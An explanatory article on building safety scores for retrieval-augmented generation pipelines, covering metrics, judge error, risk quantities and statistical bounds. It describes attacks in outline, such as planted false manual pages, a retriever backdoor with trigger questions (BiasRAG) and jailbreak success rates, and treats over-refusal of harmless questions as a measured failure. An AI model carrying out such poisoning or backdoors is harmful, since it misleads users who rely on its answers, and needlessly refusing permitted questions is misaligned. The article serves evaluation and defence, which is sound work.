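# Safety scores for retrieval-augmented generation pipelines: what one number can summarise

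## How a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline works and what can be tested

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write new text. Before the model writes an answer, a search component finds passages in a collection of documents that match the question, and the system adds them to the model's prompt. Companies use RAG to let staff or customers ask questions about their handbooks, contracts and manuals. The complete system, from the document collection to the final answer, is a RAG pipeline. An aggregate safety score combines several measurements into one number or grade meant to express how safe such a pipeline is. Its meaning depends on which part of the pipeline the evaluator tested and what they counted.

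The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model holds its factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can easily inspect or update a fact stored that way. Lewis and colleagues therefore joined a text generator of about 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

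p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the k best-matching passages z. The generator considers each passage separately, and passages that match the question better carry more weight. Replacing the Wikipedia copy updated what the system knew, with no retraining. The model's own knowledge did not go away, however. On a standard set of search questions the system still answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Controlling the documents does not fully control the answers, and this has consequences for safety testing.

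### One question through a document assistant

In a hypothetical example, an engineering company gives its staff a document assistant. The assistant's corpus, the collection the pipeline retrieves from, holds machine manuals, chemical data sheets, the staff handbook and personnel files. An apprentice asks, "Which solvent can I use to clean the coating line?"

Before the apprentice arrived, software had already split every document into chunks. Most current systems also compute an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The size of the chunks is a design choice. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split Wikipedia at paragraph breaks and merged short paragraphs until each chunk had at least 1,000 characters, which produced 20,464,398 chunks. Such choices can affect safety. If a cut falls between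 the sentence that recommends a solvent and the sentence that forbids it near open flames, the assistant may find the first without the second.

The retriever then scores the chunks against the question and returns the top k. Lewis and colleagues scored a chunk by multiplying its embedding by the question's. An and colleagues used BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and set k to five. Commercial pipelines often add steps before and after the search. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that rewrite the question first and reorder the results afterwards.

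Next, a template joins the retrieved chunks to an instruction and to the apprentice's question, and the generator, the language model as used inside the pipeline, writes the answer. In the notation of An and colleagues, slightly simplified,

r = G(i + D_k + q),

where r is the response, G the generator, i the instruction, D_k the set of k retrieved documents, q the question, and + means joining text. All k documents now sit in one prompt, whereas Lewis and colleagues ran the generator on one passage at a time. The same model without retrieval, the base model, gives

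r = G(i' + q).

The formula without retrieval removes the documents and also changes the instruction from i to i'. An and colleagues told the model to use only the documents in one case and only its own knowledge in the other, and otherwise kept the wording as close as they could. In a careless comparison, a difference caused by the changed instruction would look like an effect of retrieval.

The formula also ends at r, but the company's pipeline continues after it. A filter may check the answer for personal data or missing citations before the apprentice sees it. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) uses the term "trust layer" for citation, source filtering and abstention (declining because the documents do not contain the answer). It also describes a move towards agentic systems, in which the model determines whether to search again and what to search for. The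 formula covers only one step of such a system.

### Four objects of evaluation

An evaluator can test the company's base model, its generator with a fixed set of documents, the pipeline from end to end, or the service as staff actually use it. A safety score applies only to the one that was tested.

Testing the base model takes the least effort. To repeat the result, an evaluator needs the same model version, instruction, sampling settings, questions and judge (the model or person that labels the answers). The test can't reveal failures that depend on documents, such as a leaked personnel file, a planted instruction or an unsupported claim about a data sheet. A good result also doesn't show that the pipeline is safe, because An and colleagues found that retrieval can make a model less safe.

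In a fixed-document test, the evaluator skips the search and gives the generator documents chosen in advance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put each harmful question to a model under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that include the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that lack it, and with random harmless ones. They sensibly leave out the retriever, because a poor one may miss the dangerous document and make the pipeline look safer than its generator is. Repeating such a test requires everything the base-model test requires, plus the exact documents and template. Even then the results may vary slightly, because generators choose their words partly at random, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser caution that they ran their benchmark only once. Their design does not test, as they acknowledge, how the ranking of documents, the rewriting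 of questions and the generator's behaviour interact, and it includes no filters.

End-to-end evaluation runs a question through the complete pipeline and scores the final answer. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a paper on automated testing, gives the basic reason for testing this way, which is that correct components do not guarantee a correct system. The evaluator has to hold many things fixed, including the corpus version, the chunking, the embedding model, k, the retriever's settings, the template and the filters.

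Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured how much retrieval results change when documents are added and when the embedding model is changed. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results stayed in the top 50. That is roughly what one would expect if the new documents were as relevant as the old, since they made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. Changing the embedding model had a much larger effect. On a collection of 5,000 documents, any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. These were small collections and long result lists, so the percentages will not transfer directly to an assistant that retrieves five chunks from millions. But for testing purposes, a pipeline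 with a different embedding model is a new pipeline, so a score measured before the change does not apply to it.

An end-to-end score may not show which component caused a failure. If the assistant recommends the wrong solvent, the retriever may have missed the data sheet or the generator may have misread it, and the final answer looks the same either way. The score also usually comes from a single test account, so it can miss failures that depend on who is asking. An answer that quotes a colleague's sick leave is a data leak if an apprentice asked for it but not if a personnel officer did, so a judge can't label it without knowing who asked.

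That last kind of failure shows up only in the deployed service, with its real users and access rights. The deployed service is also the hardest to test under constant conditions. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put the same 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit posts, three times, about five hours apart. Two runs retrieved exactly the same sources in 41.8% of comparisons for questions drawn from large communities and 24.6% for those from small ones. When the sources for a large-community question matched, 89.6% of the answers were nearly identical in wording. When the sources differed, the answers were nearly identical in one of 8,657 comparisons. Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation comes from retrieval. They assume that the service generates a new answer each time, but an outside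 observer would see much the same pattern if it sometimes returned stored answers.

The refusal rate, by contrast, barely changed between their runs (1.06%, 1.06% and 1.04%). One pass over a live service may therefore be enough to estimate how often it refuses, but far from enough to establish what it says about a particular question. Outside evaluators cannot freeze such a service, but they can record the date and the account's access rights, and ask each question several times. Observing real use will still miss rare failures and attacks that nobody tried, and it seldom shows which component was at fault.

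### What the basic measures count

Most of these tests need a judge, which in automated evaluation is often a language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls the use of language models as judges increasingly central to comparing AI systems. The company's assistant can serve as an example for each measure calculated from the judge's labels.

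| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate | Share of test questions with an answer judged unsafe | 30 of 1,000 harmful questions yield advice such as how to make a toxic gas from stockroom chemicals: 3% |
| Attack success rate | Share of deliberate attacks that reach the attacker's goal | A tester plants a false manual page, and the assistant recommends a banned solvent in 12 of 60 attempts: 20% |
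| Grounding | Whether the retrieved documents support the claims in an answer | The data sheet supports the named solvent but not the stated drying time |
| Abstention | Declining because the documents lack the answer | No manual covers the coating line, and the assistant replies that it cannot find the answer |
| Safety refusal | Declining because the request is harmful | An employee asks how to poison a colleague with solvent, and the assistant declines |
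| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless question that the pipeline could have answered | The apprentice asks which solvents are poisonous, to store them properly, and the assistant declines |

All of these numbers depend on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the same answers to three automatic judges, which labelled 14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6% of them unsafe. The gap was much wider within single topics. On financial crime, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of answers and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 23.0%, probably because the four policies that ShieldGemma applied cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not fraud. An and colleagues report that their judge agreed with another on 85% of answers, but two judges that each called 90% of answers safe at random would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect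 agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. It was between 0.47 and 0.66 for the pairs of judges that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. An and colleagues report it both per attempt and per question, where a question counts as broken if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the per-attempt rate is 20% and the per-question rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, for the same pipeline.

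Refusals cause the most confusion because an abstention can look like a safety refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked the model Phi-4 what method a certain book describes for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined, citing the harmfulness of the request. With random documents about gardening, it replied that they contained no information on the book. Both replies are harmless, but the second depends on what the corpus contains, and adding the wrong document might produce an answer instead. Goyal and colleagues also counted different kinds of refusal together. Some cite safety or Reddit's policies, while others explain that a language model has no personal experiences to share.

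Abstention can be measured more exactly, with measures that Gan and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues. Suppose the company's test has 80 questions that the documents can answer and 20 that they cannot, and the assistant answers 70 of the answerable questions and 5 of the unanswerable ones. *Risk* is the share of its answers that it should have withheld, 5/75 or about 7%. *Carefulness* is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, 15/20 or 75%. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that it answered, 75/100 or 75%. Either carefulness or coverage alone can mislead, because an assistant that never answers has 100% carefulness but 0% coverage.

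### Three uses of a score

Guidance on evaluation tends to start from purpose. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the first stage of the draft benchmark guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. NIST says that automated benchmarks can inform procurement and implementation decisions but cannot meet every objective. The engineering company might want an aggregate safety score for at least three purposes, each of which requires something different from the score.

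One purpose is to choose the safer of two configurations, say k = 5 and k = 10, so only their order matters. The company must test both on the same questions with the same judge, but the judge can make mistakes as long as it is wrong equally often about both. If it misses half of all unsafe answers from each, true unsafe-answer rates of 4% and 8% are measured as 2% and 4%, and the company still picks the safer one.

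That judge is a serious problem when the company has to decide whether the pipeline is safe enough to release. If the company will tolerate at most 3% unsafe answers, the configuration with a true rate of 4% passes because its measured rate is 2%. An absolute threshold requires a judge whose error rate is known. It also requires test questions that resemble what staff will ask, because a 3% rate on hostile questions is a poor guide to the rate on an ordinary working day.

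Once the assistant is running, the company will want to know whether it has got worse. To find out, the company must keep the questions and the judge the same for months but let the corpus change, because new documents are one of the things it is watching for. An evaluator comparing configurations would instead freeze the corpus. Chance variation also matters more. If each monthly check draws a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, a rise in the unsafe-response rate from 2.0% to 2.6% is smaller than one standard error of the difference (about 0.7 percentage points), so the company would have no good reason to conclude that anything had changed.

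## Risk theory: which quantity a safety score could estimate

The quantity a safety score should estimate depends on whether the score is used to choose between configurations, approve a release or monitor a running service. Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be. A safety score can include both, one or neither. It could estimate any of at least four quantities, and these can rank the same two pipelines differently.

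### Four quantities

The *average failure rate* is the share of test questions on which the pipeline fails. It requires no information about real use, so it suits comparing two configurations on the same questions or running a monthly check with a fixed test set. The rate depends on the mix of questions, so it rises if the tester adds more hard ones, even though the pipeline has not changed.

*Expected harm in use* weights each failure mode by how often it can arise and how bad it is:

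H = Σ e_j · f_j · s_j.

Here e_j is the exposure (how many times situation j arises in a given period), f_j is the failure rate in that situation, and s_j is the severity of one failure. A company needs this quantity to weigh an assistant's risks against its benefits, or to decide which failure to fix first.

The *worst failure rate*, max f_j, is the highest rate on any dimension. It suits a release decision where good data protection must not offset bad handling of harmful requests. But tests differ in difficulty, so a tester who invents better attacks can make any dimension the worst. Chance also inflates the measured maximum. If ten dimensions all have a true failure rate of 2% and the company runs 300 tests on each, the highest measured rate will typically be a little over 3%.

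The *probability of staying within a limit* is P(L ≤ ℓ), where L is the loss in a period and ℓ is the largest loss the company will tolerate. It is useful to managers, insurers or regulators who have set such a limit, and the expected loss alone does not determine it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. The average is one harmful output a day, but if the outputs are independent, about 37% of days have none and about 26% have two or more.

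### An example with assumed exposures

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 questions in a year, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful requests. If the pipeline gives unsafe answers to 9.2% of these, a rate that An and colleagues measured for one model with retrieval, it gives 92 unsafe answers that year. If 5% of all answers contain claims that the retrieved documents do not support, it gives 50,000 ungrounded answers.

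Unsafe answers account for most of the total harm only if one of them counts for more than about 540 ungrounded ones (50,000/92). No test can supply that ratio. The company has to decide how much worse it is to tell an employee how to make a toxic gas than to give an apprentice a drying time that appears in no data sheet, so the score contains a value judgement about severity. A plain count of failures also contains such a judgement, because it sets the ratio at one. Exposure matters just as much, because the threshold would fall to about 54 if 1% of the questions were harmful.

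Suppose the company can switch from this configuration, A, to configuration B, which gives unsafe answers to only 3% of harmful requests but leaves 7% of all answers ungrounded.

| Quantity | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate on 500 harmful and 500 ordinary questions | 7.1% | 5.0% | B |
| Expected harm, if one unsafe answer counts as 100 ungrounded ones | 59,200 | 73,000 | A |
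| Expected harm, if one unsafe answer counts as 1,000 ungrounded ones | 142,000 | 100,000 | B |
| Worst failure rate | 9.2% | 7.0% | B |
| Probability of at most 100 unsafe answers in the year | about 81% | over 99.9% | B |

A is safer in only one row, but that row may matter most to a company whose staff act on thousands of answers a day. The ranking by expected harm changes when one unsafe answer counts as much as about 320 ungrounded ones. The last row would also change if the company set its limit on ungrounded answers instead.

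### What existing benchmarks report

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests provide what such calculations need. They searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related terms together with the word "benchmark", then recorded how each paper that introduced a safety benchmark defined and measured risk. They stopped at 210 papers, having found no new patterns after the first 160. This is a reasonable way to find recurring practices, but the sample is not random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. The benchmarks cover AI safety in general, including image recognition, rather than RAG in particular.

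Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only known risks that their designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two explore entirely unforeseen ones. Expected harm is summed only over the failure modes that somebody listed, so a missing one contributes zero.

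Binary rates are the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%). 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Almost all, 198 (94%), acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Designers who do more mostly check whether judges or annotators agree. Few repeat the test or vary the wording of the prompts. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling the results observed frequencies, because "probability" suggests that they apply beyond the test.

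Binary labels discard much of the information about severity. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity labels for prompts with those for the responses and found that 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. Under a binary label, a mildly violent response to a highly violent prompt can count as the same failure as a response that keeps the full violence.

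Severity grades differ in how they treat likelihood. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood in one four-level scale. In the paper's summary, "negligible" includes harms that are extremely unlikely, while "high" includes any answer whose worst-case harm is severe. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both descriptions, so the rater has to decide whether severity or likelihood takes priority. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the two on separate seven-point scales and judges likelihood for a particular user. For example, advice to take on major debt gets the top likelihood rating if the user has no income.

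*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports the average severity of the answers a model gives, the share of requests it refuses or leaves unanswered, and an "expected harm" that counts those requests as zero. Together, the three figures let a reader distinguish a model that often fails mildly from one that rarely fails but fails badly. The expected harm is an average per test question and doesn't account for exposure, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm to expect in use.

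### From benchmark rates to harm in use

Yu and colleagues show how an evaluator might add the missing factors. Their first calculation multiplies a benchmark failure rate by how common the topic is in real conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The estimates combine refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark derived from government regulations and company policies, with prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused 82.6% of the prompts on sexual content and 84.7% of those on violence and extremism. The rates are almost equal, but sexual content makes up 5.93% of the real queries and violence and extremism 0.79%. The estimates are therefore 10.3 harmful answers per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence and extremism.

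Multiplying every model's failure rate by the same prevalence can't change the order of the models within one topic, but the order can change when topics are added together. GPT-4 Turbo has a slightly higher overall refusal rate than the small Llama 3 model (71.9% against 70.9%). But adding up the estimates for the four topics that Yu and colleagues use gives about 23 harmful answers per 1,000 queries for GPT-4 Turbo and 14 for Llama, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo refuses fewer prompts about sexual content.

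These numbers are rough. The calculation counts every answer that is not a clear refusal as harmful, although AIR 2024 has a middle grade for ambiguous answers. It also assumes that real queries on a topic are as harmful as the benchmark's prompts. Yu and colleagues warn of sampling bias in WildChat and claim only that prevalence can change how one reads the scores.

Their second calculation adds severity, using copyright infringement because courts put a price on it. The inputs are

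- an attack success rate of about 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo,
- jailbreak patterns in about 1% of real queries,
- about two lawsuits per 1,000 takedown notices,
- 3.65 million queries a year on a medium-sized platform,
- a typical damages award of $31,591.

Rounded to powers of ten, these figures multiply to an expected liability of about $10,000 a year. Replacing the typical award with one two standard deviations below or above it on a logarithmic scale (about $345 or $2.9 million) would change the result to about $100 or $1 million a year. An expected value requires the ordinary mean of the awards, which a few very large awards pull far above the typical one. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 13 times the figure used here. Yu and colleagues say that they chose typical conditions over the worst case, but using the typical award instead of the mean lowers the result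 by a factor of roughly ten.

Some researchers reject this kind of calculation. Yu and colleagues discuss Dobbe's argument that AI failures emerge from interactions between people, institutions and software, so multiplying the failure rates of components may give false assurance. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields still use such estimates to find the largest contributors to risk and then add safety margins. This reply is convincing for order-of-magnitude estimates but gives much less support to a precise score.

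They also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use. This makes sense within one situation, if real attackers are at least as inventive as the testers. It does not hold for the rate over all questions, because in the example above a 9.2% failure rate on harmful requests amounts to only 92 unsafe answers per million questions.

### How far a measured rate can miss the true one

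Suppose the company runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The effect of the remaining uncertainty depends on how many requests of each kind the system receives. A 1% rate would mean 10 unsafe answers to the 1,000 harmful requests in the example, but 10,000 ungrounded answers among the million questions.

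Asking each question only once can also hide rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe when asked once can differ when asked repeatedly.

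The 74.0% does not measure a user's chance of getting a harmful answer, which is tiny for many of these questions. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on about 63% of questions, even if every answer were safe. The actual judge flagged answers on only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that it wrongly flags fewer than one safe answer in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

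To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its results. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its generator can't use it. It also holds the prompt fixed, but in a RAG pipeline the documents in the prompt may change.

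A judge's errors can distort a measured rate more than chance does. The relevant properties are its sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe answers that it passes. If f is the true rate of unsafe answers, the measured rate m is on average

m = f · sensitivity + (1 − f) · (1 − specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for correct and incorrect answers. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a true rate of 1% gives a measured rate of 3.9%, and a true rate of 3% gives 5.6%. A company that tolerates at most 3% would reject both pipelines on the measured rate, although both meet its limit. In the first case, more than three quarters of the flagged answers are safe, because safe answers are so common that the 3% the judge wrongly flags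 outnumber the real failures.

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

f = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a calibration set, a sample of answers that the judge labels too. When failures are rare, this sample must be large, because a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. Starting from the measured 3.9%, an estimated specificity of 98% instead of 97% gives a corrected rate of 2.1%, and an estimate of 96% gives a rate below zero. Lee and colleagues also provide a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 200 safe and 200 unsafe answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% failure rate being estimated. Nearly 80% of the variance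 comes from the 200 safe answers. The company should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on safe answers, and Lee and colleagues offer a procedure for dividing the labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines comparisons in which the judge errs more often on one system than on the other. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 means no better than chance. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared calibration, one comparison in this case study ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The correction multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/J, so it is most dangerous with a poor judge.

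Fiedler's study concerned correct answers rather than safe ones, but the problem could easily arise with RAG. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 2% for configuration A and 1% for B, but B quotes more hazard warnings from the data sheets and the judge wrongly flags some of them as dangerous advice. If the judge's specificity is 97% on A and 95% on B, the measured unsafe rates are 4.7% for A and 5.9% for B. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison.

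### A bound on future loss

Instead of one estimated rate, an evaluator could report a level that the average loss will probably not exceed. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, do this for RAG pipelines. They fix a configuration, such as the number of retrieved examples, and run it on N calibration questions. Each result receives a loss between 0 and 1. From the average loss R̂ and an accepted chance of error δ, they compute the bound

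α = min{ h⁻¹(ln(1/δ)/N; R̂), Φ⁻¹(δ/e; N, R̂) }.

The first term uses h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which measures how implausible an observed average of a would be if the true average were b. Inverting h gives the b at which this implausibility reaches the chosen level. The second term is a similar bound from the binomial distribution, and the method takes the lower of the two. If all 300 calibration questions have zero loss and δ is 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, the same as for 300 tests without a failure. C-RAG extends that reasoning to partial losses. It bounds the average loss over future questions but not the loss on any single answer.

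Kang and colleagues also use the method in reverse. The company sets a maximum loss, and the method returns the configurations that meet it. Trying many configurations makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides δ by the number tried. If two configurations are tried and each has no failures in 300 tests, the bound for each rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

Kang and colleagues tested their bounds using Llama-2-7b, four text-generation datasets and four retrievers. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text. The bounds held on the test samples, and retrieval lowered them. This is consistent with An and colleagues' finding that retrieval can make a model less safe, because a harmful answer may overlap closely with a reference. To bound harm, an evaluator would have to replace this loss with one that measures harm.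 If the pipeline writes several candidate answers, the evaluator should also use the loss of the worst candidate instead of the best, which Kang and colleagues use.

The main bound assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. An attacker breaks this assumption deliberately, and the company's own staff break it whenever a new product changes what they ask. Kang and colleagues therefore derive a second bound that allows for a limited shift in the distribution. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and report that the bound remains informative up to a distance of 0.2. If only the share of harmful requests changed, a rise from 0.1% to about 9.6% would correspond to that distance.

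This protection makes the bound much looser. With zero loss on 300 questions and δ at 5%, the formula gives a bound above 40% at a distance of 0.2, compared with 1% when nothing shifts. Unlimited calibration data would lower the 40% only to about 8%. The company also has to choose the distance before it has seen the future questions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has a similar limit. It predicts how risk grows when a model receives up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, but does not study what happens when the kind of query changes.

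### Comparing models without labelled answers

An organisation that only wants to know which of two models is safer may have no benchmark in its language and no labelled answers to check its judge against. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose a way to validate the comparison in this situation. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor language model questions the target model over several turns in a fixed set of scenarios. A judge then grades each conversation from 0 (most severe failure) to 4. The score is the mean grade rescaled to 0–100. Because a good mean can hide severe failures, the tool also reports the critical rate, which is the share of scenarios graded 0.

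In the first of three validation steps, the score must respond to a known difference in safety. Gautam and colleagues used eight Norwegian scenarios to compare ordinary models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been disabled. With the more capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of an altered copy 89% to 100% of the time.

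Second, the score must depend mainly on the target. The partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains once the others are set aside, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The auditor needs particular care when comparing models, because a weak one misses failures and a very strong one gives every model such a low score that the differences between them disappear.

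Third, the score must be stable. For the ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the mean of nine runs differed by 0.9. The 0.9 understates the variation because the nine runs are among the ten in the average. In a later comparison, single runs of two models had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points for a new ten-run average.

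That comparison tested Borealis against Google's Gemma 3, as a Norwegian public agency might, on 36 scenarios and at four model sizes. At the largest size, Borealis scored only 43.7 out of 100 overall, though this was 6.0 points higher than Gemma. Its critical rate was lower than Gemma's overall (15.3% against 22.8%) but 3.8 points higher in the language category. Gautam and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report the scores with the differences by category, the critical rates, the uncertainty, and the auditor and judge used. They allow claims about which model did better under the fixed test conditions, but not claims that either is safe to deploy.

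Their first step tested only whether the score responds to the loss of refusal behaviour. A company using this approach for a RAG pipeline would also need other known contrasts, such as between the normal pipeline and the same pipeline with its access checks switched off, or with a false manual page planted in the corpus.

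## Literature surveys: which failures are counted as safety failures

Anyone building a safety score has to decide which failures to count before weighting them by exposure and severity. Surveys of the RAG literature can supply a list, but they differ on which failures are safety failures. Some include nearly everything that can make an answer bad, while others include only what an attacker can cause.

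### Five ways to divide the field

Gan and colleagues divide the evaluation of a complete pipeline into safety and efficiency. They define safety as producing "stable and harmless content" even in a noisy or hazardous environment, a definition broad enough to cover false statements, leaks and stereotypes. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, include almost as wide a range of failures under the heading "Defensive RAG". By contrast, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats safety as one of six parts of trustworthiness and uses the word mainly for defence against attackers.

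Two surveys deal with security alone. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the three classic goals of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the pipeline produce content the attacker chose, an attack on availability stops it from answering legitimate questions, and an attack on confidentiality extracts protected information.

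| Survey | Top-level categories | What "safety" or "security" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Under safety: robustness, factuality, adversarial attacks, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability | Reliability, security and harmless content |
| Sunil and colleagues | Efficiency, defensive RAG, user-centred interaction, complex reasoning | Under defensive RAG: false statements, harmful content, bias, privacy and attacks |
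| *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* | Reliability, privacy, safety, fairness, explainability, accountability | Mainly security against attackers |
| Tran and colleagues | Attacks on accuracy, privacy and fairness | Security against attackers |
| Xu and colleagues | Attacks on integrity, availability and confidentiality | Security against attackers who exploit external knowledge |

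Suppose the apprentice asks how long a coating must dry before the part goes into the oven. The assistant answers "twenty minutes" without expressing doubt. The data sheet gives two hours, and nobody has tampered with anything.

Gan and colleagues count statements that the retrieved documents contradict or do not support as safety failures. They list factuality under safety and measure it partly by the hallucination rate, which is the frequency of such statements. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* instead treats these errors as a reliability problem, in a separate chapter on reliability. Tran and colleagues count a wrong answer only if an attacker induced it. Xu and colleagues consider such errors a matter of ordinary quality, so they exclude RAGBench, a benchmark that measures how well answers use the retrieved documents. A safety score based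 on Gan and colleagues' list would therefore include these errors, while one based on Xu and colleagues' list would not.

If a resentful employee had changed "two hours" to "twenty minutes" in the data sheet, Tran and colleagues and Xu and colleagues would both count the answer as a safety failure, although the apprentice would put the part in the oven just as early as after an honest misreading. Excluding honest misreadings makes sense for surveys meant to match attacks with defences, because a check for tampered documents does not prevent them, but it makes less sense for a score meant to express how much harm a pipeline does.

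The security surveys also disagree about how to classify attacks. BiasRAG corrupts the retriever's training so that certain trigger questions retrieve biased material about a chosen group. Tran and colleagues class it as an attack on fairness, while Xu and colleagues, who have no fairness category, place it among manipulations of retrieval. Xu and colleagues have a category for attacks that block legitimate answers, which is missing from Tran and colleagues' three objectives.

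Copying any one of these lists could leave out something important. Neither security survey covers a pipeline that answers a user who asks how to make a toxic gas, if no document has been planted. An and colleagues measured this kind of failure. Gan and colleagues mention harmless content in their definition, but none of their six headings is about harmful requests.

### Candidate failure modes and where they arise

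Sorting threats by component helps expose such gaps. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each threat to the construction of the database, the retriever or the generator. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected the step between retrieval and generation, where software packs the retrieved chunks into the prompt. Prompt space is limited, so a long, irrelevant chunk can push out a warning that the answer needed. The table below uses all four locations and adds failures that can occur without an attacker.

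| Failure mode | Where it can arise | Example | Denominator for a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | Generator, retrieved documents, output filter | The assistant explains how to make a toxic gas | Harmful requests |
| Ungrounded answer | Retriever, prompt construction, generator | It states a drying time that no data sheet gives | Answers given |
| Poisoned document | Corpus | A false manual page leads it to recommend a banned solvent | Attempts with a planted page |
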